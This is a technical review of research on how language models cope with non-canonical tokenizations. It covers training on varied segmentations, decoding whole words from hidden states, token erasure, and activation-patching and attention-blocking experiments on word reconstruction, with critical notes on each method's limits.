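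Varied fine-tuning may have achieved more on LangGame, where it removed a gap of almost 30 points, because the questions were about spelling and Steger and colleagues used a learning rate 40 times as high. Stronger training on varied text might also help more in other languages, but nobody has yet tried it in those most affected.

### Accidental exposure

Zheng and colleagues describe the segmentations in their benchmark tests as "entirely unseen during training". This is roughly right for any particular sequence, but models may have had more relevant training than the phrase suggests.

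Some training on non-canonical tokenizations is deliberate. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model's tokenizer has tokens that combine punctuation with line breaks. If a full stop and a line break usually form one token, they seldom appear as two in training, and the model may handle a prompt that ends with the full stop alone less well. DeepSeek therefore split "a certain proportion" of these tokens at random during training. As Zheng and colleagues note, DeepSeek published no experiment that isolates the effect. The splitting affected only punctuation and line breaks, so it can't have taught the model that t/he spells "the", but DeepSeek-V3 was still trained on some non-canonical sequences. Outsiders can't rule out similar practices for models whose developers keep their training data private.

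Ordinary text also provides indirect practice. Rare words and names require a model to combine several tokens, but each word is normally split the same way every time. To learn that two different token sequences can stand for the same word, a model needs text in which a word appears in more than one form. Related forms that share no tokens, such as "dictionary" and "dictionaries" (split as diction/aries), come close to this, as do words that appear with and without a leading space or in capital letters.

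Typos probably also give models practice with unusual segmentations, because a single wrong letter can break a familiar token into unfamiliar pieces while the context still shows which word the writer meant. Provilkov and colleagues found that training on varied segmentations helped with typos. For German to English, BPE-dropout improved translation by 1.5 BLEU points on clean text and by 2.3 points on text with random misspellings, which neither the BPE-dropout model nor the baseline had seen in training. It seems plausible that practice with typos also helps models handle unusual segmentations, but this is untested.

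In text that spells words out, such as "c-a-t-s", single-letter tokens appear near the whole word. Steger and colleagues' results with small models suggest a link here as well. Training with StochasTok raised the models' accuracy on TokSuite's questions in spelled-out text from 26.7% to 46.7%, and on text with keyboard errors from 29.3% to 41.5%. But accuracy on contractions fell from 58.5% to 41.5%. These percentages are consistent with test sets of only 15, 41 and 41 questions, so the gain on spelled-out text may be only three more correct answers.

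Two training methods could add non-canonical sequences to the training data. In reinforcement learning, if the software stores the original token IDs, a model trains on exactly the tokens it generated, including the occasional non-canonical ones. Some models, including DeepSeek-V3, also learned to fill in missing text from the passages before and after it. If developers create these gaps by cutting the text at arbitrary characters, some words are split into two parts that the tokenizer encodes separately. Nobody has measured how much either method contributes.

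### Is exposure necessary?

Models with several billion parameters do not seem to need deliberate training on varied segmentations, though their developers may have used random splitting without saying so. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B answered re-split questions well, while the 50-million-parameter model trained on canonical tokenizations wrote nonsense after re-split prompts. Larger models may learn more from the indirect practice in ordinary text. No one has trained a large model on text without that practice, so it is unknown whether they need it.

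Training on ordinary text is not enough for a model to handle non-canonical tokenizations well. Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B must have seen many rare words and typos in training, yet both scored close to chance or only modestly above it on science questions tokenized character by character.

Deliberately exposing models to varied segmentations during pretraining is not enough either. Steger and colleagues trained small models with and without StochasTok, then fine-tuned them on letter tasks from CUTE, using either canonical tokens or Uniform-K. The table shows percentage accuracy on canonical questions and on the most damaging segmentations that a search found.

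| Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Canonical | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical | Canonical | 62 | 7 |
| StochasTok | Canonical | 79 | 21 |
| Canonical | Uniform-K | 74 | 43 |
| StochasTok | Uniform-K | 86 | 71 |

Pretraining on varied segmentations improved the model's knowledge of spelling, but most of its robustness disappeared if it was then fine-tuned on canonical segmentations. Fine-tuning on varied segmentations improved robustness more than pretraining on them did, and doing both worked best. Training on varied segmentations therefore helps, most clearly for small models and for tasks about letters. In the only direct test of varied fine-tuning on a larger model answering general questions, the benefit was about one point.

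An experiment could separate general learning from memorised splits by applying StochasTok to only half of the words in the training text, then testing the model on re-split words from the other half. If the training also improved the model's handling of these words, the model would have learned something general about how tokens spell words.

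## Finding whole words in hidden states

A model that answers a re-split question correctly may have combined the pieces into whole words, or it may have worked with the pieces directly. Researchers call this combining detokenization. They look for it by decoding hidden states, or translating vectors inside the model back into tokens or words.

### How to decode a hidden state

The simplest method compares the hidden state with the input embedding of every token in the vocabulary. Both are lists of the same length (4,096 numbers in Llama 2 7B), so multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding up the results gives each token a score. The token with the highest score is the best match.

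Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, and the embeddings were (3, 1) for "cats" and (0, 2) for "ts". The model receives "cats" split into ca/ts. If the hidden state at "ts" is (0.5, 2) after the first layer, "cats" scores 3.5 and "ts" scores 4, so the state matches the fragment better. If it is (2, 1) a few layers later, "cats" scores 7 and "ts" scores 2, so the state matches the whole word better.

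This method is a variant of the logit lens, which normally uses the output embeddings to show what the model would predict next. Input embeddings are better suited to showing which word the model has just read.

Comparing embeddings can only find words that have their own token. For other words, researchers can use the method from *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024). It inserts the hidden state into a second prompt and lets the model continue from there. The prompt might be "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)", with the hidden state in place of the embedding of X. If the model writes "unhappiness", the hidden state contained enough information to identify that word.

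Ghandeharioun and colleagues caution that the layers after the insertion can add information that was not in the vector. So even when the model produces the word from the vector, the vector may not contain the whole word.

### Telling words from non-words

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) used both methods, mainly on Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. They first tested whether hidden states differ between real words and non-words. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made the non-words by shuffling tokens between them. Each token kept its usual position, so "ing" still came at the end.

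A probe classified each string as a word or non-word based on the four known examples with the most similar last-token hidden states. In the first layers, its accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy rose quickly between layers 2 and 6 and peaked at 89% at layer 13. The probe misclassified some rare words, such as "Unitarianism", as non-words, and some plausible non-words, such as "nonwith", as words.

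The hidden states might reflect only that certain tokens often occur together, not that they form a word. To test this, Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment with the second-last token of words that had at least three. The tokens up to that point also often occur together, but the probe reached only 61%. This supports the idea that a complete word matters, although the second-last token's hidden state also contains less information, since in a three-token word it can reflect only the first two tokens.

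### Reading back split words

In the experiment most relevant to non-canonical tokenization, Kaplan and colleagues took words that normally have a single token and split each one at random into two to five tokens. They gave the model each split word after the 100 tokens that preceded it in a Wikipedia article, then checked whether the last piece's hidden state was closest to the embedding of the whole word.

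They also tested single-token words with typos, which the tokenizer splits by itself. For example, "development" with two letters swapped becomes de/vel/p/oment. For words that normally take several tokens, they used the prompt that asks the model to repeat a word.

| Input | Recovered at the best layer | Recovered in at least one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Single-token words, split artificially | over 80% (layer 15) | 93.2% |
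| Single-token words with a typo | about 40% (around layer 15) | 66% |
| Natural multi-token words | 64% (layers 5 to 7) | 77.4% |

Chance can't explain the result for split words, because a random guess would have to pick the right token out of 32,000. Context explains little of it, since recovery was only slightly lower without the preceding text, and words with typos were recovered half as often despite having the same kind of context. Most of the information must have come from the pieces themselves.

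The rate for split words fell again after the middle layers, perhaps because the hidden state increasingly represents the next token. The same general pattern appeared in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Yi 6B.

For 22.6% of the natural multi-token words, the model couldn't repeat the word correctly from any layer's hidden state. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that it may not have learned these as words. But the repetition prompt requires the model to write several tokens correctly from a single unfamiliar vector, so the model may represent some of these words in a form that the prompt can't extract.

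### Gathering the pieces

Kaplan and colleagues propose that the model builds a word in two steps. Attention first moves information from the word's earlier pieces to its last piece, and the feed-forward blocks then supply the representation of the whole word.

For the first step, they measured attention in 5,571 two-token words. In layers 1 and 2 (counting from 0), the second token attended to the token before it much more than single-token words did. In layers 3 to 17, it attended to that token less than single-token words did. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) reached a compatible result for GPT-2 by analysing the first layer's parameters, without running the model on any text. It found that attention in that layer favours tokens that are close together and tokens that are related, as the pieces of a word usually are.

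For the second step, Kaplan and colleagues decoded the vectors that the feed-forward blocks add to the hidden state. They used words with typos and compared each vector with the input embedding of the correctly spelled word. They report a match for 85% of words in the paper's introduction, but for 70% in the section on the experiment. The lower figure is only slightly above the 66% of these words that they could read from the hidden states. The timing is more informative, because the word appeared in the feed-forward output a few layers before it appeared in the hidden state.

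They interpret this as the model retrieving a stored word. The timing suggests that the feed-forward blocks help produce the word, but the blocks could be computing it from the pieces instead of retrieving it. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) use an intervention to argue against a simple lookup.

### The fading of the original tokens

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, examined whether the last piece of a word, if it comes to represent the whole word, also keeps a record of the pieces. They expected it to, but found that it loses information about them. They trained probes on every layer of Llama 2 7B to predict the token at a given position, the three tokens before it and the one after it, then applied the probes to 80,606 multi-token words from Wikipedia.

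At the last token of these words, the probes quickly became worse at identifying both that token and the ones before it. Feucht and colleagues place this loss at around layer 10 and call it erasure. It also occurred at the last token of names, so the probes could no longer identify "Star" from the hidden state at "Wars" in "Star Wars". The effect was much weaker at the first and middle tokens of names. Llama 3 8B showed the same pattern.

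Some loss of information about the input token is normal. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes could identify the input token easily in the earliest layers and less easily in the middle ones, after which accuracy partly recovered. Erasure is the unusually steep loss at the end of a word or name, as one would expect if a representation of the whole were replacing its parts.

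"Erasure" is a strong term for this, since Acharya and colleagues found that later layers still contain some information about a word's letters. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) separated information about a word's meaning from information about its surface form, using the hidden state of the word's last token.

The original tokens also remain accessible at their own positions. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied how models repeat text from earlier in a prompt. Some attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention layer, attend to the next token to copy. Others attend to the last token of the next word, where information about the whole word is concentrated. When Llama 2 7B is about to copy "windowpane", split as window/p/ane, the first kind of head attends to "window" and the second to "ane". A model can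 therefore repeat text either token by token or by meaning.

### The idea of an inner lexicon

Kaplan and colleagues use the term "inner lexicon" for the set of words that a model can represent as units, which they believe is larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues propose much the same idea, which they call an "implicit vocabulary". Theirs includes names and expressions such as "break a leg", whose meaning can't be worked out from the separate words.

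Feucht and colleagues tried to list this vocabulary by searching text for sequences that show erasure. They score a sequence of n tokens by averaging 2n + 1 changes in the probes' probabilities between layer 1 and layer 9. One is the change in the probability of the last token, as read from its own hidden state. The others are the changes in the probabilities of the two preceding tokens, as read from the hidden state of each token in the sequence. A drop for a token inside the sequence raises the score, and a drop for one outside it lowers the score. For example, when "Calgary" is split as Cal/g/ary, the incomplete sequence g/ary scores lower because the probability of "Cal" drops at "g".

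In 500 Wikipedia articles, the method found about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2. Of these, 44.9% were multi-token words or names, but the method missed more than 98% of the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama 3 it found about 900 sequences, and only 5% were words or names. Many of the others were phrases such as "gold medalists". These might be real units for Llama 3, whose larger vocabulary already covers more words, but there is no independent list to check them against. Erasure is clear on average over thousands of words, but it doesn't reliably show whether a model knows a particular word.

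A more practical test is whether a model can use a decoded representation in place of the original pieces. Kaplan and colleagues took the hidden states of multi-token words that Llama 2 could repeat and converted them into embeddings for new tokens. They adjusted these embeddings with a short training run but left the model unchanged. With the new tokens, its accuracy at predicting the next token on Wikipedia text was 51.9%, almost the same as the original 52.2%. When they started from the average embedding of each word's pieces, with the same training, accuracy was 47.3%. The hidden states therefore contained useful information about each word that was missing from the average of its pieces.

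Llama 2 had little opportunity to learn an entry for ca/ts, so its lexicon is probably not a list with one entry for each token sequence. To reach "cats", the model must apply something more general, such as knowledge of how tokens are spelled. Kaplan and colleagues describe the lexicon as "soft", meaning that the model may combine several vectors to form a word and may retrieve the same word in more than one layer.

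Mehta and colleagues found that models also build words through intermediate pieces. When Qwen3 30B received the name "Layla" as L/ay/la, the researchers could decode "Lay" from the hidden state at "ay" in the first layer and "Layla" from the state at "la" in the fifth. Similar sequences of merges appeared in several languages, including English and Gujarati. New embeddings based on decoded words worked poorly in languages that the model does not officially support, which suggests that its word representations are weaker in those languages.

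### The word recovery score

Kaplan and colleagues split one word at a time, whereas a character-level prompt splits all of them. Yang and colleagues measured how many canonical tokens they could decode from such prompts. They compared the hidden state at every character with all the input embeddings and kept the five best matches. Their word recovery score for layer ℓ is:

R(ℓ) = |T ∩ P(ℓ)| / |T|

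T is the set of distinct tokens in the canonical version of the text. P(ℓ) is the set of tokens that appear in any top-five list at layer ℓ, and the vertical bars give the number of tokens in a set. For example, "What is natural gas?" might have five canonical tokens, including the question mark. If the lists contain all of them except "natural", the score is 4/5, or 80%.

The table gives each model's highest score in any layer, followed by the accuracy it lost with character-level prompts, in percentage points.

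| Benchmark | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 96.8% / 3.5 | 53.8% / 2.3 | 69.9% / 35.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 96.6% / 4.0 | 55.4% / 4.0 | 71.2% / 33.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 96.4% / 5.9 | 51.1% / 9.1 | 55.9% / 33.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 95.7% / 7.8 | 51.6% / 8.2 | 58.6% / 30.8 |

All three models reconstruct at least half of the canonical tokens by this measure. The scores developed through the layers in much the same way when Yang and colleagues split the canonical tokens at random into smaller vocabulary tokens instead of single characters. The random-split scores are harder to interpret, because any tokens left whole would have been easy to recover.

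Longer tokens were generally harder to recover, especially for Qwen:

| Characters in the token | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83% | 86% | 89% |
| 3 | 90% | 76% | 83% |
| 4 | 91% | 63% | 75% |
| 5 or more | 82% | 39% | 72% |

Yang and colleagues suggest that longer tokens are harder because the model has to gather information from more positions. This doesn't explain why length matters so much more for Qwen than for Gemma.

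### Why the scores do not predict accuracy

Qwen and Llama don't show the pattern one would expect if models needed to recover words to understand character-level prompts, which is that models with higher recovery scores lose less accuracy. Qwen has the lowest recovery score on every benchmark and loses less than 10 points, while Llama scores higher and loses more than 30. Only Gemma fits the pattern. Qwen's result is even more surprising because it scores 39% on long tokens, which include most of the words that distinguish one science question from another.

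Timing may explain part of this. Gemma recovers most tokens in the early layers. Llama recovers only about a quarter of them there and most of the rest in the middle and late layers, which may be too late to help it understand the question. Yang and colleagues found that within the Qwen and Gemma families, models with stronger early recovery also lost less accuracy. But timing can't explain everything, because Mistral 7B lost far more accuracy than Qwen even though its scores change similarly across layers.

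The scores may also not be comparable between models. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 3B each use a single embedding table for both input and output, while Qwen2.5 7B uses two. With a shared table, a hidden state that predicts a word can look the same as one that represents a word the model has just read. This could raise the scores of Gemma and Llama, particularly in the late layers. Qwen's later hidden states are less likely to resemble input embeddings, so Qwen may represent many words in a form that the score doesn't detect.

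The comparison of Qwen models that led Yang and colleagues to reject shared embeddings as an explanation can't settle this question, because the models differ in size as well as in their embedding tables. It also provides little evidence about the late layers. Decoding the same hidden states with probes trained separately for each model would show whether the words that seem to be missing from Qwen's hidden states are actually absent.

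### Limits of the score

The word recovery score can overstate how many words a model recovers. A character-level question of 100 characters produces 500 entries in the top-five lists, and a token counts as recovered if it appears anywhere among them. With a vocabulary of 128,000, 500 random guesses would include a given token only about 0.4% of the time, but a model can use context to guess upcoming words. While reading "natural", it may already predict "gas", and the score would count "gas" as recovered before the model had read it.

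Yang and colleagues addressed this with a stricter version that counts a token only if it appears in a list at one of its own characters. The scores fell slightly, but the differences between the models remained. They also varied Gemma's lists from one to 20 entries, which changed the height of the curves but not their general shape. The stricter version still can't fully separate reading from prediction, because a model may guess a word from its first few letters.

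The score also gives every token equal weight, so common words such as "the" count as much as the word the answer depends on. Punctuation marks count equally too, and they should be easy to recover because they are usually the same token in both versions of the text. A model could therefore recover 90% of the tokens in a question without recovering its subject.

### Why decoding does not prove use

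Even a perfect decoding method would show only that the information is present. The model may not use it, as in the letter-counting experiment by Datta and colleagues. Llama's late word recovery may be a similar case.

A model with a low score may still have word representations because, as Busigin and Pinter point out, a split word could be useful to the model without resembling its single-token form. Yang and colleagues therefore also removed the decoded words from the hidden states to see whether the model's answers got worse.

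## Tests that alter hidden states and attention

Researchers can run a stronger test than decoding by changing the hidden state, or the attention that feeds into it, and checking whether the model's output changes too. Busigin and Pinter did this with single words split into two to six pieces, and Yang and colleagues did it with whole questions split into characters.

### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces part of a model's internal state with the corresponding part from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure:

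1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in".
2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its internal vectors.
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one vector, such as the output of one feed-forward block, with the saved version.
4. Check how far the prediction has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".

Repeating this for every layer shows where the model handles the information that differs between the prompts.

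Copying a vector from a run that works into one that fails tests whether that vector is sufficient to produce the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether the original vector was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of an imaginary mechanism that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the two words together. Inserting the head's output into a run on two random words does not produce "Prize", because the neuron responds only when "Peace" is also present. Copying the head's output from the random-word run into the original run does prevent the completion.

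Split words pose the same problem because a word usually depends on all its pieces. Busigin and Pinter addressed it by comparing words that share one piece.

### Measuring whether a model rebuilds a word

Busigin and Pinter worked mainly with Llama 2 7B and 8,933 English words that its tokenizer encodes as one token. They gave the model each word twice without any context, once as a single token and once in pieces. Reconstruction similarity, which they call "canonicity", compares the resulting hidden states:

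similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a is the hidden state at the last piece, b is the hidden state of the single token, and the bars denote vector length. The value is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Both vectors come from the second-last layer (layer 30, counting from 0) because the final layer reshapes the hidden state to predict the next token.

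When similarity was higher, the model's top prediction for the next token more often matched its top prediction after the intact word. The two matched in 78% of cases in the fifth of splits with the highest similarity (0.97 on average), but in only 24% in the lowest fifth (0.65 on average).

Two splits of "advanced" show the effect. After ad/vanced, the model predicts continuations such as "technology", as it does after the whole word. After advance/d, it predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treats the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". The next table gives four more words, taken from those whose best and worst splits differ most, with similarities in brackets.

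| Word | Best split | Worst split | Top predictions after the worst split |
|---|---|---|---|
| shown | sh/own (0.96) | show/n (0.29) | ights, roll, eth |
| median | med/ian (0.92) | media/n (0.26) | ation, in, ama |
| gender | g/ender (0.98) | ge/nder (0.36) | 8, k, - |
| cried | c/ried (0.92) | cr/ied (0.29) | ie, it, e |

Splits that follow a word's structure can evidently be worse than splits that ignore it. "Advance" and "show" are complete words, so the model is presumably more likely to treat the next letter as the start of another word. Putting the word in a sentence might prevent some of these mistakes.

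### Two stages in Llama 2

Busigin and Pinter built thousands of pairs in which one split succeeds and the other fails, with a difference in similarity of at least 0.30. The two splits share either their first piece or their last:

| Shared piece | Successful split | Failed split |
|---|---|---|
| First | fo/lder (0.94) | fo/od (0.51) |
| Last | po/or (0.91) | err/or (0.48) |

For po/or and err/or, the last position starts with the same embedding in both runs, so any later difference there must come from the first piece through attention. Busigin and Pinter saved the output of an attention layer at "or" in the po/or run and inserted it into the err/or run. They then measured how closely the final hidden state resembled that of "poor".

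Patching the attention output in layer 1, the second layer of the model, raised the average similarity to the successful word from 0.44 to 0.69. The successful splits scored 0.91, so the patch closed 53% of the gap. No other single component had as large an effect. The patch also increased how often the model's top prediction matched the one for the successful word, from 3.5% to 27.6% of cases. Inserting the attention output from an unrelated word closed only 8% of the similarity gap and barely changed the predictions.

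Attention also carries information between separate words, so Busigin and Pinter tried the same patch on pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat". These have no single-token form, so they compared the patched run with the run that supplied the attention output. By this measure, the patch closed 6.2% of the gap for separate words and 50.8% for split words.

Attention contributes almost the same signal for fo/lder and fo/od because they share their first piece. Patching the attention output of layer 1 closed 1% of the gap, while patching the output of its feed-forward block closed 53%. Patching in the feed-forward output from an unrelated word closed 12%. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention brings a signal from the first piece and the feed-forward block combines it with the last piece.

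The experiment with fo/lder is less conclusive than the one with po/or. The output of the feed-forward block may include information it computed from "lder" alone, and inserting this into the fo/od run would help even if the model had not combined the two tokens. Output from another word with the same ending, such as ho/lder, would be a better control than output from an unrelated word.

Another test suggests that the block in layer 1 matters. Setting its output to zero at the last piece lowered the similarity of successful splits from 0.95 to 0.78. That is still well above the average for the lowest fifth, so the block is only partly responsible for the similarity. Zeroing the block in layer 0 had a similar effect, while removing any one block after layer 3 had almost none.

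### What the attention heads pass on

Three attention heads in layer 1 account for most of the signal. Patching head 27 alone closed 17% of the gap, and patching heads 24 and 28 together closed 7%. Patching all three closed 39%, more than the sum of the separate effects.

In an attention head, vectors called queries and keys determine how much the head takes from each position, and vectors called values determine what it takes. Nearly the whole effect came from the values at the first piece, because the heads attend to that piece in both runs.

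At this stage, the vectors that the three heads write only weakly resemble the embedding of the whole word. Their average cosine similarity with it is 0.053, compared with −0.01 for the other heads. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity only about 0.016 away from zero, so a consistent 0.053 is a real shift towards the word. The strength of this shift predicted fairly well which splits would succeed (a rank correlation of 0.52).

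### Words in more than two pieces

The researchers used pairs of words that differ in their first piece, such as part/ic/ipa/tion and ant/ic/ipa/tion, and patched the hidden state at the last piece of one word into the run on the other. For two-piece words, this closed 80% of the gap by layer 2. Three-piece words took until layer 5, but six-piece words only until layer 6. When only the middle piece of a three-piece word differed, layer 3 was enough, since the information had less far to travel.

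The middle tokens help pass information along the word. "Ic" and "ipa" are the same tokens in both words, so their hidden states can differ only because of information from "part" or "ant". When Busigin and Pinter copied these states from the failed run into the successful one, reconstruction got worse. Each middle position mattered for two or three layers, starting about one layer later than the position before it.

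The positions can partly compensate for one another. Corrupting all the middle pieces at layer 2 lowered the similarity by 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words. The latter drop was 1.6 times the sum of the drops from corrupting each piece alone. Because most of the similarity remained, much of the information must reach the last piece directly or at other layers.

### Twelve models and the role of position

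Busigin and Pinter repeated the experiments on twelve models from eight families, with 410 million to 7.1 billion parameters. Both stages appeared in every model, but some models needed many more layers. The difference follows the way each model represents the order of its tokens:

- **Learned absolute positions** give every position in the text its own vector, which the model adds to the token's embedding.
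- **Rotary encoding** rotates the queries and keys so that attention depends on the distance between tokens.
- **ALiBi** lowers attention scores in proportion to distance.

The table shows how much of the gap the whole hidden state closed at layer 1, and the first layer at which it closed 80%.

| Position encoding | Models | Gap closed at layer 1 | 80%, two pieces | 80%, four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
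| Rotary | Llama 2, Gemma 2, GPT-J, three Pythia models | 52–83% | layers 1–3 | layers 5–6 |
| ALiBi | BLOOM | 51% | layer 5 | layer 17 |
| Learned absolute | GPT-Neo, two GPT-2 models, two OPT models | 2–26% | layers 5–10 | layers 11–17 |

Size, training data and tokenizer do not divide the models in this way. GPT-J and GPT-Neo share a tokenizer and training dataset, but GPT-J, which uses rotary encoding, reached 80% at layer 1, while GPT-Neo, which uses learned positions, reached it at layer 5. However, GPT-J is also more than four times as large, and no two models in the set differ only in position encoding. Training otherwise identical models with different encodings would show whether the encoding is the cause.

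Busigin and Pinter suggest, but did not test, that models with learned positions first need several layers to work out which token comes directly before another. However, attention in GPT-2's first layer already favours nearby and related tokens, and *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* traces the preference for nearby tokens to the learned position vectors. The slower models may therefore find the right piece early but need longer to use it, or their early attention may not be selective enough.

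### Predicting success from an early layer

If most of the reconstruction happens early, an early hidden state should predict whether it will succeed. Busigin and Pinter tested this with a probe built from the top and bottom fifths of splits, ranked by reconstruction similarity. They averaged each group's hidden states at layer 2 and subtracted the low-similarity average from the high-similarity one, which gives a direction from failure to success. The probe scores a new split by how far its hidden state lies along that direction.

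The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would give 0.5. For Llama 2, it was 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in Wikipedia sentences. A direction learned from isolated words still reached 0.91 on different words in sentences. Across all twelve models, with each probe at the layer where the gap was 80% closed, the AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences.

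Leaving out the middle 60% of splits makes the task easier, so the probe would be less accurate on an ordinary mixture of words. The probe also predicts similarity to the single-token form, not whether the model will answer a question correctly.

### Removing words from character-level prompts

Yang and colleagues tested whether models need recovered words to answer questions, using the same three models and four benchmarks as in their decoding experiments. At every character of a canonical token, they changed the hidden state h as follows:

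h ← h − (h · w) w

The vector w is the token's output embedding, which the model normally uses to predict that token. The change is meant to remove only the part of h that points in the direction of w. It was applied from a chosen layer through the last.

Accuracy fell substantially when the removal began in the early layers but hardly changed when it began in the late layers. In Qwen and Llama, early removal greatly reduced accuracy even though only about a quarter of the canonical tokens were decodable by the point where it began. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models depend on the words they recover early.

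Three features of the experiment weaken this conclusion. First, the formula removes exactly the intended part of h only if w has length 1, and Yang and colleagues do not mention scaling w to that length. The formula multiplies the part of h along w by 1 − |w|². With a length of 0.5, three quarters of that part would remain. With a length of 2, it would reverse direction and triple in size, and the next layer would repeat the operation. If the vectors were not normalised, the size of the disturbance would vary between tokens and models.

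The paper also reports no control that removes random directions, which would show how much of the damage comes from disturbing the hidden states at all. Each removal continues to the last layer, so starting earlier also means intervening in more layers. Removals that start late do no harm, so the late layers alone are not responsible for the damage, but removing the words only in the first few layers would be a cleaner test.

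### Blocking attention within a word

Yang and colleagues' other intervention stops the letters of a word from exchanging information. They set the attention scores between letters of the same canonical token to minus infinity before the model turns scores into weights, which makes those weights zero. The letters can still attend to other words.

Blocking attention also lowered accuracy most when it began in the early layers. Blocking it in only the first five layers reduced the word recovery score in all three models, which supports a specific role for early attention in assembling words.

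In one example, Yang and colleagues split the question "What is the capital of France?" into single characters and blocked attention only among the six letters of "France". The probability of "Paris" fell from 0.9998 to 0.18, while "Rome" received 0.17, "Berlin" 0.12 and "Madrid" 0.07. The model still represented the question as asking for a capital, but it had lost most of the information about which country. "Paris" remained the most likely answer, perhaps because later positions could still combine the separate letters.

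Yang and colleagues write that the mask stops the letters of a word from attending to one another, but their published formula also stops each letter from attending to itself. For example, a letter might give 40% of its attention to itself, 30% to the other letters of its word and 30% to the rest of the prompt. Blocking only the other letters would raise the share for the rest of the prompt to 43%. Blocking the letter itself as well would raise it to 100%, so the letter would take in far more unrelated material.

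The experiment's program may have treated this case differently from the formula. Either way, a useful control would block the same number of connections between letters of different words. The "France" example makes general damage a less likely explanation, but it is only one question.

### Do models look words up or compose them?

Kaplan and colleagues proposed that feed-forward blocks retrieve stored words. This builds on *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), which compares each block to a memory with many entries. Every entry has a key, which responds to some pattern in the input, and a value, which is a vector to add to the hidden state. The block's output is a weighted sum:

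output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …

Each v is a value, and each m depends on how well the input matches the corresponding key. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that a block typically has four times as many entries as the hidden state has numbers.

Kaplan and colleagues supported their proposal by removing some feed-forward outputs in Llama 2 7B. They split words such as "eating" into eat/ing and looked for layers where the feed-forward output at "ing" matched the whole word. They found a match in about 5% of layers. When they set those outputs to zero, they could decode only 18% of the words from the hidden state, down from 85%. Removing the same number of random outputs had little effect.

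That test is slightly circular, because the same decoding method selects the outputs and measures the damage. A test with capital cities avoids this problem. When country names were split in two, the model named the right capital 88% of the time. Removing random feed-forward outputs lowered accuracy to 74%, and removing those that matched the country's name lowered it to 41%. The matching outputs clearly matter, but the test does not show whether the block retrieved them or computed them from the pieces.

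Busigin and Pinter argue for continuous composition. They multiplied the output of layer 1's feed-forward block by factors from 0 to 4. Reconstruction similarity rose smoothly from 0.78 at a factor of 0 to 0.95 at a factor of 1, then declined. They take the smooth curve as ruling out retrieval of a discrete entry, which they reason would produce a sudden step.

The experiment cannot rule out retrieval, because it scales the block's output after the block has produced it. If the hidden state is (1, 0) and the block retrieves a stored word, (0, 1), then adding 0.5, 1 or 2 times the retrieved vector gives a cosine similarity to the word of 0.45, 0.71 or 0.89. The curve is smooth even though the retrieval was all or nothing. A better test would gradually change the block's input, for example from "err" to "po", and check for a sudden change in the output. It should examine words individually,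 since an average over many words could hide steps at different points.

The two accounts are also more similar than their terms suggest. A weighted sum of stored vectors can vary continuously, and Kaplan and colleagues already describe their lexicon as combining several vectors.

### Early effects and later readability

Patching experiments locate most of the reconstruction in the first few layers of Llama 2, but Kaplan and colleagues could not decode many split words until about layer 8, and decoding worked best at layer 15. The two methods measure different things. Decoding works only if the hidden state resembles the word's input embedding more than any other token's, but patching can work without that resemblance, as long as later layers can turn the hidden state into the right word.

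A hidden state at layer 2 can therefore contain enough information to identify "poor" without resembling the word's embedding. Later layers then make the word easier to decode. Kaplan and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They asked the model to repeat words that naturally take several tokens, and this worked best with hidden states from layers 5 to 7. Those words were different, so the comparison is only approximate.

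The same explanation may apply to Yang and colleagues' finding that early removals do the most harm, even where few words are decodable. The weak signal from Llama 2's three attention heads shows that a signal can affect the outcome long before it is strong enough to make the word the best match. But Yang and colleagues had no control for random directions, so general damage could explain part of their result.

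Two results still appear to conflict. Kaplan and colleagues found that removing feed-forward outputs that matched the word did serious damage, and they place the role of these outputs from about layer 3 or 4 onwards. Busigin and Pinter found that removing any one block after layer 3 hardly mattered. Redundancy could explain both results. Heimersheim and Nanda describe components that take over when another fails, so each looks unimportant when removed alone. If several blocks can supply the same word, removing every output that matches it would do much more harm than removing a single block.

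### Words and models that patching has not reached

Reconstruction similarity compares a word with its single-token form, so Busigin and Pinter could study only words that have their own token. This excludes most rare words and technical terms, and many names. Mehta and colleagues decoded intermediate stages in the assembly of words without their own token, but nobody has used these patching experiments to check whether the same two stages assemble these words.

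Low similarity also does not prove that the model failed to understand a word. Among the fifth of splits with the lowest similarity, about one in four still led to the same top prediction as the intact word. Busigin and Pinter's experiments explain how a split word comes to resemble its single-token form, but they do not rule out other ways the model could recover the word's meaning.

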